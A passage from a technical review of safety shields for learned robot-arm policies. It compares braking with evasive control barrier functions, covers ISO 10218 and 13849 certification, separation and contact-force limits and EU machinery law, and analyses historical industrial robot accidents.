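|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77 | 80 | 67 |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100 | 97 | 32 |
| Handover, SmolVLA (a small VLA model) | 77 | 80 | 41 |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63 | 63 | 85 |

With PACS, the arm was never in an unsafe state. "Unsafe" means a contact was possible and the arm had more energy than the limit for that contact, so the last column does not mean the arm was hitting someone for most of the run. The shield and the scoring use the same criterion, so the zeros do not rule out an error in that criterion or in the tracking.

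The limit for feeding was 0.001 joules, chosen to protect the eye. At that limit, an arm with an effective mass of two kilograms could move no faster than about 3 centimetres per second. The success rate did not fall, but a policy for a task with a deadline might not work at such low speeds.

### The comparison with a control barrier function

Römer and colleagues also ran the sorting task with a control barrier function that steered the arm away from the person. The arm succeeded in 43 per cent of runs with the barrier, compared with 80 per cent with PACS. With 30 runs each, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The recorded paths show that the barrier pushed the gripper into places the demonstrations never covered, and the policy often failed to recover from them.

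The gap was larger in simulation, where a sphere moving across the table took the place of the person. Over three tasks, the barrier averaged 4 per cent success and PACS up to 72 per cent. The paper's headline advantage of 68 per cent is the difference between these figures in percentage points, but the barrier had to avoid all contact, while this version of PACS could allow gentle contact. When PACS also had to avoid all contact, it succeeded in 69 per cent of runs, 65 points more than the barrier.

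Römer and colleagues compare task completion but give no rate of safety violations for the barrier in the sorting task, so the result does not show which method protected the person better. Their team included developers of the SARA shield, and they tested only one barrier design. A barrier that lets the arm slow down along its path as well as move aside might have done much better.

PACS has a corresponding weakness with stationary obstacles. If a person rests an arm across the planned path, the robot waits until the person moves their arm. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work.

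### Moving out of the way

Ferraguti and colleagues chose evasion because they wanted the robot to keep working at full speed. They put a barrier on every link and estimated the person's motion from two depth cameras. Kalman filters, which combine noisy measurements with a model of motion, merge the two views. The shield selects the joint accelerations closest to the nominal ones. They implemented the shield on a UR5, a six-joint arm from Universal Robots, with an operator nearby.

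Their barrier has an older form. Instead of a function h that falls to zero at the boundary, it uses a function B that grows to infinity there, with the condition

Ḃ ≤ γ/B

If B = 1/h, this means ḣ ≥ −γh³, so the permitted approach speed drops much faster near the boundary than under the linear rule. But B is undefined at the boundary and has no useful meaning beyond it, so the condition cannot be used to guide the arm's recovery once a person has come too close.

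Ferraguti and colleagues write that their optimisation guarantees that the robot reaches its target without getting stuck, but this does not hold in general. The later result by Reis and colleagues, described earlier, shows that barriers in such programs can themselves create points where the robot stops.

Palmieri and colleagues tested a two-armed mobile robot that harvests table grapes in a laboratory and in an outdoor vineyard. The robot can both slow down and move out of a person's way. They argue that constant evasion disrupts the task, while an arm that can only slow down may stall if somebody stops on its path. Weights in their program determine how much the robot slows and how much it deviates from its path. Because the robot has spare joints, it can also move its arms farther from the person without moving the grippers.

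The controller handles conflicts by solving a series of quadratic programs in order of priority. If joint limits come first and the gripper's motion second, the first program finds the smallest possible violation of the joint limits, which is normally zero. The second finds the best gripper motion that does not increase that violation. A designer who uses a single program with penalties has to choose weights large enough to produce the same order of priority.

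### A barrier that predicts the robot's braking

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, bring braking into the barrier itself. ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Their barrier is

h = d_min − C

where d_min is the smallest predicted distance between robot and person if the robot begins an emergency stop now, and C is a margin of 25 centimetres. The prediction assumes that the robot continues for 0.15 seconds before it reacts and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, while the person keeps their present acceleration.

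Suppose the robot approaches at 0.5 metres per second. It needs 0.35 seconds to stop and covers 12.5 centimetres in that time. The distance at which h reaches zero then depends on what the person is doing:

| Person's motion | Distance at which h = 0 (m) |
|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.38 |
| Approaching at 1.6 m/s but slowing by 2 m/s every second | 0.81 |
| Approaching steadily at 1.6 m/s | 0.94 |

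A conventional rule that always assumes an approach at 1.6 metres per second would require 0.94 metres of separation. The barrier lets the robot work much closer to someone standing still. But if that person stood 40 centimetres away and suddenly lunged at 1.6 metres per second, a robot that could only brake would still be moving at about 0.4 metres per second when they met. The SARA shield's no-contact version would have treated this lunge as possible.

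Parma and colleagues put the barrier into two controllers for a UR10e arm. Method I follows its reference as closely as the barrier allows and can swerve freely. Method II can also slow down along its path, and it penalises departures from it. They compared both with a baseline that stays on its path and uses the conventional speed rule. All three received the same recorded human movements for 15,000 simulated seconds:

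| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached (%) | Average speed relative to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, slows only | 41 | 100 | 0.15 |
| Method I, swerves | 994 | 62.9 | – |
| Method II, slows and swerves | 789 | 92.9 | 0.81 |

The 63 per cent reduction in average trajectory error reported in the abstract compares Method II with Method I, both of which use the barrier. The average error fell from 3.8 to 1.4 centimetres in simulation and from 2.3 to 1.1 centimetres, or about 51 per cent, on the real arm. The baseline cannot leave its path, so the reduction does not measure any advantage over it.

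The baseline's 41 laps are also weak evidence against braking in general, because the baseline always assumed a person was rushing towards the robot, while the barrier methods used the person's measured motion. That difference alone could explain much of the barrier methods' gain.

Method II also has a "tube" constraint that limits how far each joint can deviate from its planned position. The published width is 4.43 radians (254 degrees) for the first two joints and more for the others. Unless the unit is a misprint, a tube this wide hardly restricts the arm, so the smaller error must come mainly from the penalty and from slowing down.

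In a live test with camera tracking, the barrier function h became negative several times. This means that the predicted distance between the arm and the person fell below 25 centimetres, not that the arm touched anyone. Sometimes the arm was already retreating, but at other times it was still moving towards the person because it could not reverse quickly enough. The controller therefore did not keep the robot in its safe set, although Parma and colleagues conclude that the framework mathematically guarantees safety. They suggest a larger margin C to allow for errors in the estimated human motion.

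### Braking or moving aside

The evidence favours braking as a learned policy's first response when people are nearby. The proof for braking covers any human movement below a speed limit, and braking keeps the policy in familiar positions. In Römer and colleagues' tests, PACS also needed only 0.20 milliseconds of computing time per check, compared with 0.64 for the barrier.

Moving aside is more useful when a person stays in the way or moves towards an arm that has room to retreat. However, Method I's evasive movements made the arm miss waypoints and carried it into the operator's area. If a planner chooses a new route while the arm is at rest, the same reachability check could verify the route before the arm moves.

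### How people respond to a robot that stops for them

Pereira and colleagues studied what people think of such a robot once they are used to it. They recruited 28 people aged 22 to 30 with little or no experience of robots. Each person completed 12 trials spread over three days. The participants fetched puzzle pieces one at a time from the base of a moving Schunk arm and assembled the puzzle at a nearby table. A motion-capture system tracked markers on their hands, elbows, shoulders and neck.

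The arm used reachability analysis with 15 participants, slowing or stopping only when necessary. With the other 13, it stopped whenever they entered a fixed zone around its workspace. The arm's median idle time was 36 per cent lower with reachability analysis (36.2 seconds) than with the fixed zone (56.6 seconds). The two groups did not differ significantly in the time they needed for a puzzle.

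Participants in both groups felt safer after 12 trials than after one. The groups showed no difference after the first trial, but by the end, those with the fixed zone felt safer than those with the more efficient reachability method. This difference had a p-value of 0.01 but was one of nine questionnaire comparisons, so the result needs repeating. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the fixed zone felt safer because the robot stopped earlier and farther away. Six of the 15 people in the reachability group said they needed more time to adapt to the robot, compared with one of the 13 in the fixed-zone group.

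Most participants did not mind making the robot wait, and only one person in each group found it annoying. Only three of the 28 disagreed that they felt safer when it waited. Some misunderstood what the robot was doing. One believed that the arm would speed up afterwards to make up for lost time, and another thought that it was learning to adapt to them. Pereira and colleagues propose lights or a display to show when the robot is slowing down for someone.

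The test conditions were mild. The tool moved at no more than 0.43 metres per second, nothing in the task could trap a hand, and the motors were loud enough that one participant could hear whether the arm was moving. Factory workers wearing ear protection would lose that cue, and a larger arm or a sharp tool might make people more cautious.

The study did not include a robot that swerves. One participant in the reachability group watched which way the arm was going and took pieces from the other side, which works only if people can predict the arm's path. Parma and colleagues warn that evasive movements could confuse an operator, but they measured the robot's performance, not the operator's reaction. It remains to be tested whether people recoil from a sudden evasive movement or step into its path.

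## Safety standards, certified limits and measured contact thresholds

The tests with people show how a shield performs while its computer, cables and sensors all work, but some of those parts will fail over years on a factory floor. For certification, an engineer defines a *safety function*, such as stopping the arm at a boundary, and shows from the function's design and components that a fault is very unlikely to disable it.

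### What the ISO standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for industrial robots in two parts, and revised both in February 2025. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the robot itself. ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) covers the *application*, which includes the arm, gripper, workpieces and task program. A learned policy replaces the task program, so installing a new policy changes the application even if the arm stays the same.

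The new edition also incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO does not use the term "collaborative robot" in either part, because only an application can be collaborative. The same arm may be harmless with a soft gripper but dangerous with a knife. ISO (2016) still lists the specification as current. Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the committee that introduced the specification, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that she expects it to become a standard in its own right.

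The standard covers speed and separation monitoring, power and force limiting, and hand-guided control, in which a person leads the arm.

Both parts apply to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and whose operators are working adults. ISO excludes medical uses, healthcare, consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, but includes laboratory automation. The feeding task in the PACS experiments and a robot in a private kitchen would therefore need other standards.

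### Certified limits on joints and space

The safety-rated counterpart of a workspace cylinder is the *restricted space*, the part of the arm's reach that limiting devices leave open to it. ISO lists four kinds of limiting:

- Mechanical limiting uses a hard stop that the joint cannot pass.
- Electro-mechanical limiting uses a device such as a switch that stops the joint at a set position.
- Software-based limiting compares measured positions with stored limits and stops the arm if it exceeds one.
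- Dynamic limiting changes the restricted space during operation, for example to close off one side of a table while someone loads parts there.

A software limit on one axis corresponds to the joint-limit barrier, and one in space corresponds to the cylinder. These functions usually stop the arm instead of computing the smallest safe correction, so the designer has to allow for the distance the arm travels before it stops. ISO 10218-1 includes functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance, and a mandatory annex on how to measure both.

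Suppose a certified limit trips when the tool is 62 centimetres from the axis. The tool can move at up to 0.5 metres per second, the safety controller reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The tool travels up to 5 centimetres before braking starts and another 2.5 centimetres while it brakes, so it can end up 69.5 centimetres from the axis. The area for people must begin beyond that distance.

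A designer can also put an ordinary barrier at 60 centimetres, inside the certified limit. While the barrier works, the tool slows smoothly and the certified limit never trips. The designer must still calculate the stopping distance from full speed, because the certified limit is there in case the barrier fails and the tool arrives at that speed.

A certified safety function can still reliably enforce the wrong boundary if its settings are wrong. Universal Robots' safety planes, described earlier, restrict only the elbow and the spheres around the tool. The integrator, the company that assembles the application, might enter the wrong radius or leave a knife out of the tool's dimensions. ISO 10218-2 therefore has a separate clause on checking the settings of safety functions.

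Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping an action midway can also create risks. For example, if an arm stops while pouring hot water, the water may keep flowing.

### How performance levels work

ISO 13849-1 rates safety functions from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e. The rating depends on the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, which is one that leaves the function unable to act. A relay stuck in the "on" position can be a dangerous failure, but a broken wire that stops the arm unnecessarily is not.

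For most robots the relevant level is PL d, which covers dangerous failure rates between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. The 2011 standard required PL d with a two-channel design, or the equivalent on the safety integrity level (SIL) scale. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that designers may now also use other designs that reach PL d or SIL 2, if the dangerous failure rate stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

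That limit amounts to one dangerous failure in about 2.3 million hours, or 258 years of continuous operation. In a fleet of 10,000 arms that each run 2,000 hours a year, it would permit about nine such failures a year. A failure leads to an injury only if somebody needs the function before anyone discovers the fault.

Nobody can confirm such a rate by running the robot. By the rule used earlier for test episodes, it would take about 6.8 million hours without a dangerous failure. Engineers calculate the level from three properties of the design instead:

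- The *category* describes the architecture. Categories B and 1 have a single channel. Category 2 adds automatic tests. In category 3, usually built with two channels, no single fault disables the function.
- The *mean time to dangerous failure* describes how long the parts in each channel last.
- The *diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own tests detect.

In a two-channel joint limit, two processors can each read a separate sensor on the joint and stop the arm if their readings disagree. According to Ferraro and colleagues, a category B design can reach at most PL b, and a category 1 design at most PL c. PL d requires category 2 or higher, with good enough parts and diagnostics.

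ISO 10218-2 now gives default levels for individual functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO committee, lists some of them:

| Safety function | Result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions cease | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that the protective device controls cease | PL d or SIL 2 |
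| Reduced speed | Speed stays at or below 0.25 m/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

A designer may choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

ISO 10218-1 also defines a class of weak robots, Class I, whose safety functions need only PL b. The moving parts of a Class I arm weigh at most 10 kilograms, its tool cannot exceed 0.25 metres per second and it cannot press with more than 50 newtons. The arm must meet these limits without help from any safety function. For example, a joint that can turn at 2 radians per second moves a tool 0.7 metres away at 1.4 metres per second, so an arm with such a joint is not in Class I even if a shield holds the tool to 0.25 metres per second.

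### Why a correct barrier does not earn a performance level

Suppose the CBF-QP from the earlier sections runs on the same computer as the policy. The following faults could each defeat it:

- The network takes up the processor and the shield freezes for 200 milliseconds. The motors keep following the last command, and at 0.5 metres per second the tool travels 10 centimetres.
- A memory error changes the stored radius from 0.6 to 6 metres. The program then finds the exact solution for a cylinder ten times too wide.
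- A joint sensor sticks. The calculated distance to the wall stops changing while the arm keeps moving.

The theorem assumes that the shield keeps running with the right numbers, so none of these faults contradicts it. A performance level concerns how often such faults occur and whether the system detects them in time. An ordinary computer is a single channel, and its maker normally doesn't publish a rate of dangerous failures.

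Certified brakes do not make up for this. Ferraro and colleagues find that a robot stop rated PL b in series with a gripper stop rated PL c can be rated PL b at most when the individual failure rates are unknown. If the rates are known, the designer adds them. For example, if a person detector, a controller and a braking circuit each have a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, their combined rate is 6 × 10⁻⁷. That is still within PL d but above the new limit, so the designer would need the two-channel route.

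One solution is to run the barrier on a safety controller. This is realistic for a fixed cylinder and joint limits, because the calculation is short. Two identical channels would share any programming error, so ISO 13849-1 also has rules for how developers specify, write and test safety software. A shield like AEGIS would be far harder to certify, because the developers would also have to certify the vision-language model and the object detector. The other solution is to leave the shield uncertified and put certified limits behind it, as in the example with the two radii. The barrier then improves the robot's behaviour, but people's safety does not depend on it.

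### The separation distance

For speed and separation monitoring, ISO puts the required distance in a mandatory annex. In the simple form familiar from ISO/TS 15066, with constant speeds until braking begins, it is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the reaction time, T_s the stopping time and B the distance the robot covers while it brakes. C is the distance a body part can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

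In this example, the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1.0. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

1. The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres before the robot is at rest.
2. The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it starts braking.
3. It covers another 0.15 metres while braking.

The total is 0.89 metres before the three allowances. If a scanner at ankle height detects only the person's legs while their hand is 0.8 metres ahead of their legs, the distance rises to 1.69 metres. Position errors of 5 centimetres each for the person and the robot bring it to 1.79 metres.

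The robot's speed counts more than once, because a faster robot also takes longer to stop. With the same reaction time and deceleration, the distances without allowances are:

| Robot speed (m/s) | Stopping time (s) | Required distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.89 |
| 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.92 |

An extra 0.1 seconds of camera delay would add 0.26 metres to the required separation at a robot speed of 1.0 metre per second, because the person and the robot both keep moving during the delay. If the person were running at 3 metres per second, the required separation would be 1.45 metres instead of 0.89.

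The safety function includes the person sensor as well as the controller and the brakes. The depth cameras and motion-capture systems in the research experiments measured positions accurately, but accuracy alone does not give them a performance level.

### Contact limits and how researchers measured them

When contact is allowed, the designer needs to know how fast the arm may be moving when it hits someone. Ferraguti, Bertuletti and colleagues, in *A control barrier function approach for maximizing performance*, set out the calculation in ISO/TS 15066. It treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k that absorbs all the energy of the impact:

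½μv² = F²/2k

Solving for the speed at which the force F reaches its limit F_max gives

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The reduced mass μ combines the body part's effective mass m_h with the robot's effective mass m_r:

1/μ = 1/m_h + 1/m_r

The specification estimates m_r as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the payload, including the tool.

Suppose a hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, and the limit for a brief impact is 280 newtons. If the hand is trapped against a table, it cannot recoil, so μ equals the robot's full effective mass. With half the force limit for the trapped hand, the same energy balance gives:

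| Robot's effective mass (kg) | Speed limit, hand free to move (m/s) | Speed limit, hand trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.37 | 0.18 |
| 80 | 1.32 | 0.06 |

Making the robot ten times heavier hardly changes the permitted speed for a free hand, because the light hand moves away, but lowers it by two thirds for a trapped hand. The trapped case is only a rough estimate, since the spring model leaves out the force of motors that keep pushing after the impact. Ferraguti and colleagues also built a barrier that slows an arm to the contact speed before it can reach a person.

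Most of the limits come from a study of pain at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a flat metal probe, a little over a centimetre across and with rounded edges, against volunteers until the pressure began to hurt. According to ISO/TS 15066, the volunteers were 100 healthy adults, tested at 29 places on the body. Its pressure limits are the 75th percentile of the recorded values. About three quarters of the measurements were at or below the limit, so an application can comply and still hurt many people. The limits are meant to prevent injury, and Ferraguti and colleagues describe the permitted harm as no worse than a bruise.

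The designer has to check both pressure and force. According to IBF Solutions, pressure usually matters most for sharp-edged parts and force for broad or padded surfaces. A push of 50 newtons over half a square centimetre produces 100 newtons per square centimetre. Ferraro and colleagues report that this is below the pain limit for every body area in the Mainz study, which supports the 50-newton rule for Class I robots. They also found two different contact areas in the test procedure, 0.5 and 1 square centimetre. The same force produces half as much pressure over the larger area.

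Designers cannot use the Mainz data to set a limit for blades. Ten newtons on a knife edge 10 millimetres long and 0.02 millimetres wide produce a pressure of 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, and the edge cuts skin instead of pressing on it. The data are also of little use for protecting children or older people with fragile skin, because the volunteers were healthy adults.

ISO 10218-2 has one annex that gives contact limits and another that describes how to validate an application with contact. Both are guidance, not requirements. An integrator can use an instrument to measure the force and pressure the real arm exerts on contact, as the developers of the SARA shield did. The result holds only for the tool, speed and posture tested. A learned policy that takes a different route can strike in a posture nobody measured, so the integrator needs certified limits on speed and position to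 ensure that contact in use is no worse than the worst case tested.

### A certified arm without a fence

Mantis Robotics, a Californian company, sells the MR-1, an arm for work without fences that detects approaching objects with sensors on the arm. In *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), the company claims that the MR-1 is the first high-speed industrial arm of this kind to be certified to both standards. It says that SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing company, certified the arm and that all 47 of its safety functions reach PL d.

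The details of the announcement list ISO 10218-1, which covers only the robot. A buyer still has to assess the complete application, including the gripper, workpieces and program. The certificate is evidence that the safety functions keep working when components fail, but it does not show that a given learned policy can use the arm safely around people.

Mantis Robotics gives a top speed of 10 metres per second and a reach of 0.9 metres. At that speed, the tool would travel one metre during a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. Even if the arm then braked at 50 metres per second squared, the formula would require about 2.5 metres between the robot and a person walking towards it. The arm therefore has to slow down well before anyone comes within reach, and the company says it does so automatically. The announcement gives no reaction time or stopping distance, so readers cannot work out how fast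 the arm may move beside a person.

### European law on learned safety components

In the European Union, a robot must meet legal safety requirements before a company can sell it. On 7 September 2026, the EU listed both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. According to IBF Solutions, if a manufacturer follows these standards, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Directive and, according to IBF Solutions, applies from 20 January 2027.

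The Regulation counts software as a safety component if a company sells it separately to perform a safety function, its failure would endanger people, and the machine could run without it. A shield sold as an add-on for robot arms could fit this description. The Regulation exempts machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories. This exemption covers many of the arms in the experiments described so far.

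The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the safety components that need assessment by an independent body, including those that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A cylinder enforced by a fixed formula uses no machine learning, so it falls outside this category even if it checks a learned policy. A network that locates people for a keep-out cylinder contributes to a safety function and could belong to it.

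The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, describes a dispute over whether the term covers only systems that keep learning in use or also those that stay fixed after training. Most deployed networks, including most person detectors, stay fixed after training, so on the narrower reading the rule for self-evolving components would not require an independent assessment for them.

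Updating the policy can also count as a "substantial modification", which the Regulation defines as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new protective measures. Retraining a box-handling arm to handle knives might qualify.

The rules changed again in July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, adds that the European Commission must adopt further legal acts to supply the detail. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because machinery has left the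 stricter part of the AI Act even though AI increasingly performs safety functions. Whether workers lose protection will depend largely on what the Commission writes into those acts.

### Robots that have to balance

Braking a fixed arm and then cutting its power usually ends the dangerous motion, but a humanoid robot that loses power may fall on someone. Most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable by themselves, as the engineers' association IEEE (2025) points out in a report on humanoids. The British standards body BSI notes that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility and that ISO 13482, a standard for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

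ISO is drafting a standard for industrial robots that actively balance, ISO 25785-1, which has reached committee review. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work began in July 2025 and is planned to take three years, which would put publication in 2028. Novanta is a technology company that belongs to the working group. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a second part on complete applications is to follow.

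A workspace cylinder around a humanoid's body moves with the robot, so nobody can mark it on the floor. The robot can also fall outside the cylinder. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall that keeps both hands within 0.6 metres of its axis can still hit someone about 1.7 metres from its feet when it topples.

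## Accident and injury records

Regulators and insurers have recorded robot injuries for decades. Most of the robots appear to have been conventional industrial machines that repeat programmed motions, so the records cannot show how often a learned policy would hurt someone. But they show what people were doing when an arm struck or trapped them, and some are detailed enough to judge whether a shield would have helped.

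### Deaths, severe injuries and compensation claims

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 confirmed deaths. Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), found them by searching a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "cobot". In at least 32 of the deaths, the robot was moving under its own power when it touched the victim.

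Since 2015, OSHA has required employers to report any work injury that leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital stay. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in these reports. Milder injuries appear in insurance records. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identifies 1,076 claims, and in 85 per cent of them the worker missed a week of work or less.

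| Source | Years | Count | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 25 people caught or compressed, 5 struck |
| Sanders and colleagues, stationary robots | 2015–2022 | 54 accidents, 66 injuries | Mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso |
| Sanders and colleagues, mobile robots | 2015–2022 | 23 accidents, 27 injuries | Mainly fractures to the legs and feet |
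| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | Open wounds (22% of diagnoses), bruises (20%), arm sprains (9%), back sprains (6%) |

In Layne's data, five times as many people died from being trapped as from being struck. *Robots make workplaces safer but bring risks*, an article by the supplier MSC Direct, reports a similar pattern in a study of 369 accidents in South Korea, where over half involved trapping and a third collisions. For a shield that allows contact, the energy limit is also stricter for trapping than for collisions.

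Maintenance is the most common setting in the fatality records. Layne found it mentioned in 24 of the 41 deaths, or 59 per cent. The true number may be higher, because many of the descriptions are short. From 2005 onwards, when the descriptions were more detailed, 16 of 22 mentioned maintenance. Seventeen descriptions specified the maintenance work, and in 12 of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

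Many of the Ohio injuries had causes that no shield could have prevented. Overexertion accounted for 222 claims, and falls, slips and trips for 114. The robot had no power in at least 202 claims. The categories most likely to include an arm hitting or trapping someone are "struck by" an object, with 301 claims, and "caught in or compressed by" equipment, with 144. Together they make up 41 per cent of the total, but some of those injuries probably came from falling parts or other machines.

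### Gaps in the records

The true numbers are almost certainly higher. Layne expects the keyword search missed some deaths, and an earlier count by NIOSH found 61 deaths in the shorter period from 1992 to 2015. The difference is probably due to different definitions of a robot. Ohio's insurance data exclude most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and Suresh and colleagues note that some workers do not file claims for fear of retaliation.

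Keyword lists can also include irrelevant cases. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" include a death from natural causes.

None of the three US studies can give an injury rate per hour spent near robots, because nobody recorded those hours. Annual claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent over the study period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed, but fewer people working near robots could have produced the same fall. The deaths Layne counted stayed roughly constant, at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot have therefore probably fallen.

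*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) cites a rate of one accident for every 40 robots in Sweden in 1977. If each robot ran for 2,000 hours that year, this was one accident per 80,000 robot-hours. But the data are nearly 50 years old, and this rate is per hour of robot operation, not per hour that people spent within reach of the robots.

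The Ohio study classifies 76 per cent of its claims as involving collaborative robots, but its definition covers applications such as welding, assembly and material handling, which conventional industrial arms also perform. The figure therefore does not show that arms designed to share a workspace with people caused three quarters of the injuries.

### Kenji Urada, 1981

Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* reports that Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over a safety fence to repair a robot arm, although unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power. He accidentally activated the arm while it was in manual mode, and it crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to switch it off.

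Hackaday's account is second-hand. Sanderson and colleagues describe a similar death in Japan, in which a repairman climbed over a fence and the robot pushed him into a grinding machine, but they give no name or date.

A workspace cylinder would probably not have saved him. Someone repairing an arm usually stands next to it, well inside any cylinder that leaves the arm room to work. A joint-limit barrier would have helped only if the arm had to leave its normal range of motion to crush him, and neither account gives the arm's position.

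A person-aware shield could have stopped the arm if it had checked manual commands as well and its sensors had covered the whole fenced area. A shield that checks only a learned policy's output would not intervene when someone moves the arm with a hand-held control. OSHA's *Employee crushed to death by activated robot* describes a similar 1994 case, in which a worker holding the robot's controls apparently activated it while bending over a wheel to check some settings. The robot came to collect the wheel and pinned him against it. Because the robot had to reach the wheel to do its job, no fixed cylinder could have kept it away from him.

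### The die-casting death of 1984

The most detailed record concerns a 34-year-old operator at a US die-casting company. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes what its investigators found when they visited the plant about a month after the accident. The robot took castings from one machine, dipped them in a tank and placed them in a press. On 21 July 1984, the operator entered the robot's working area, probably to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air hose. He either climbed the safety rail or walked through one of its gaps, one of which was 81 centimetres wide. The rear of the robot then pinned him against a steel safety pole.

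The robot stalled against the operator's chest but kept pressing. A worker nearby heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. The operator died five days later.

A workspace cylinder around the tool would not have prevented this, because the rear of the robot trapped him. Extending the barrier to the whole robot might not have helped either, if the rear turned about the base like the elbow in the earlier example.

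A joint-limit barrier could have kept the robot's rear away from the pole. If the rear is 0.8 metres from the axis, it has to stop about 22 degrees short of the pole to leave a 30-centimetre gap for a person's chest. But Sanderson and colleagues report that the robot kept pressing to complete its programmed path. Its normal cycle therefore left a gap narrower than the depth of a person's chest, and a limit that prevented this would also have interrupted the task.

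The company had installed the pole to stop the arm if it moved erratically, so the pole was a crude workspace limit. A certified joint limit might have stopped the arm without creating a place where the robot could trap someone. An ordinary CBF shield could not have replaced the pole, because its safety proof holds only if the robot follows commands, and the pole was there in case the robot did not.

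A person-aware shield would probably have prevented the death if it had modelled the rear of the robot and its sensors had covered that side. A shield that protects only the gripper, such as AEGIS, would not have prevented it. Limiting the energy of the first contact would not have been enough. X-rays showed no injuries to the operator's bones or internal organs, which suggests that the lasting pressure did more harm than the initial blow. Sanderson and colleagues suggest software that reverses the robot when it meets an obstruction.

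The investigators thought the operator's behaviour may have been the main cause, since a training course he had finished three weeks earlier warned against entering. But they found that neither he nor the management had recognised the danger between the robot and the pole. They recommended painting the robot's full range of motion on the floor, which for this robot would have to include the area behind it.

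### The closed door, 2019

The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* relays an OSHA summary of an accident on 5 February 2019. A worker troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed its interlocked door. The robotic arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines. OSHA's list of accidents under the keyword "Robot" covers February 2019 but does not include this one.

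An interlock normally keeps a machine from running while its door is open, so closing the door from the inside removes that protection. The summary omits what started the arm, where the worker stood and whether the arm was in its usual working area, so we cannot tell whether a workspace cylinder or a joint-limit barrier would have helped. A person-aware shield could have prevented the injury only if it had sensors inside the machine and closing the door did not override them.

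OSHA's *Case Study 2* describes an employer who also relied on an interlocked gate. A worker entered a robot's cage without cutting the power and freed a jammed arm. This tripped a light sensor, which started the arm's cycle. The robot hit the worker's arm and injected it with grease. The employer maintained that the robot could not move while the gate was open and that anyone inside would notice the gate closing.

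### The reset, 2024

SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes the death of an 18-year-old worker on 2 December 2024. He went into a robot's enclosure to clean a sensor. Sensors at the entrance stopped the robot as he went in, but did not keep it stopped while he was inside. A colleague who did not know he was still there reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him.

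The entrance sensors detected him entering but did not prevent a restart while he was inside. A shield that checks the whole enclosure at every control cycle could have kept the robot still after the reset, unless he was hidden behind equipment. A fixed cylinder or joint limit would have helped only if the sensor he was cleaning was outside the robot's permitted reach.

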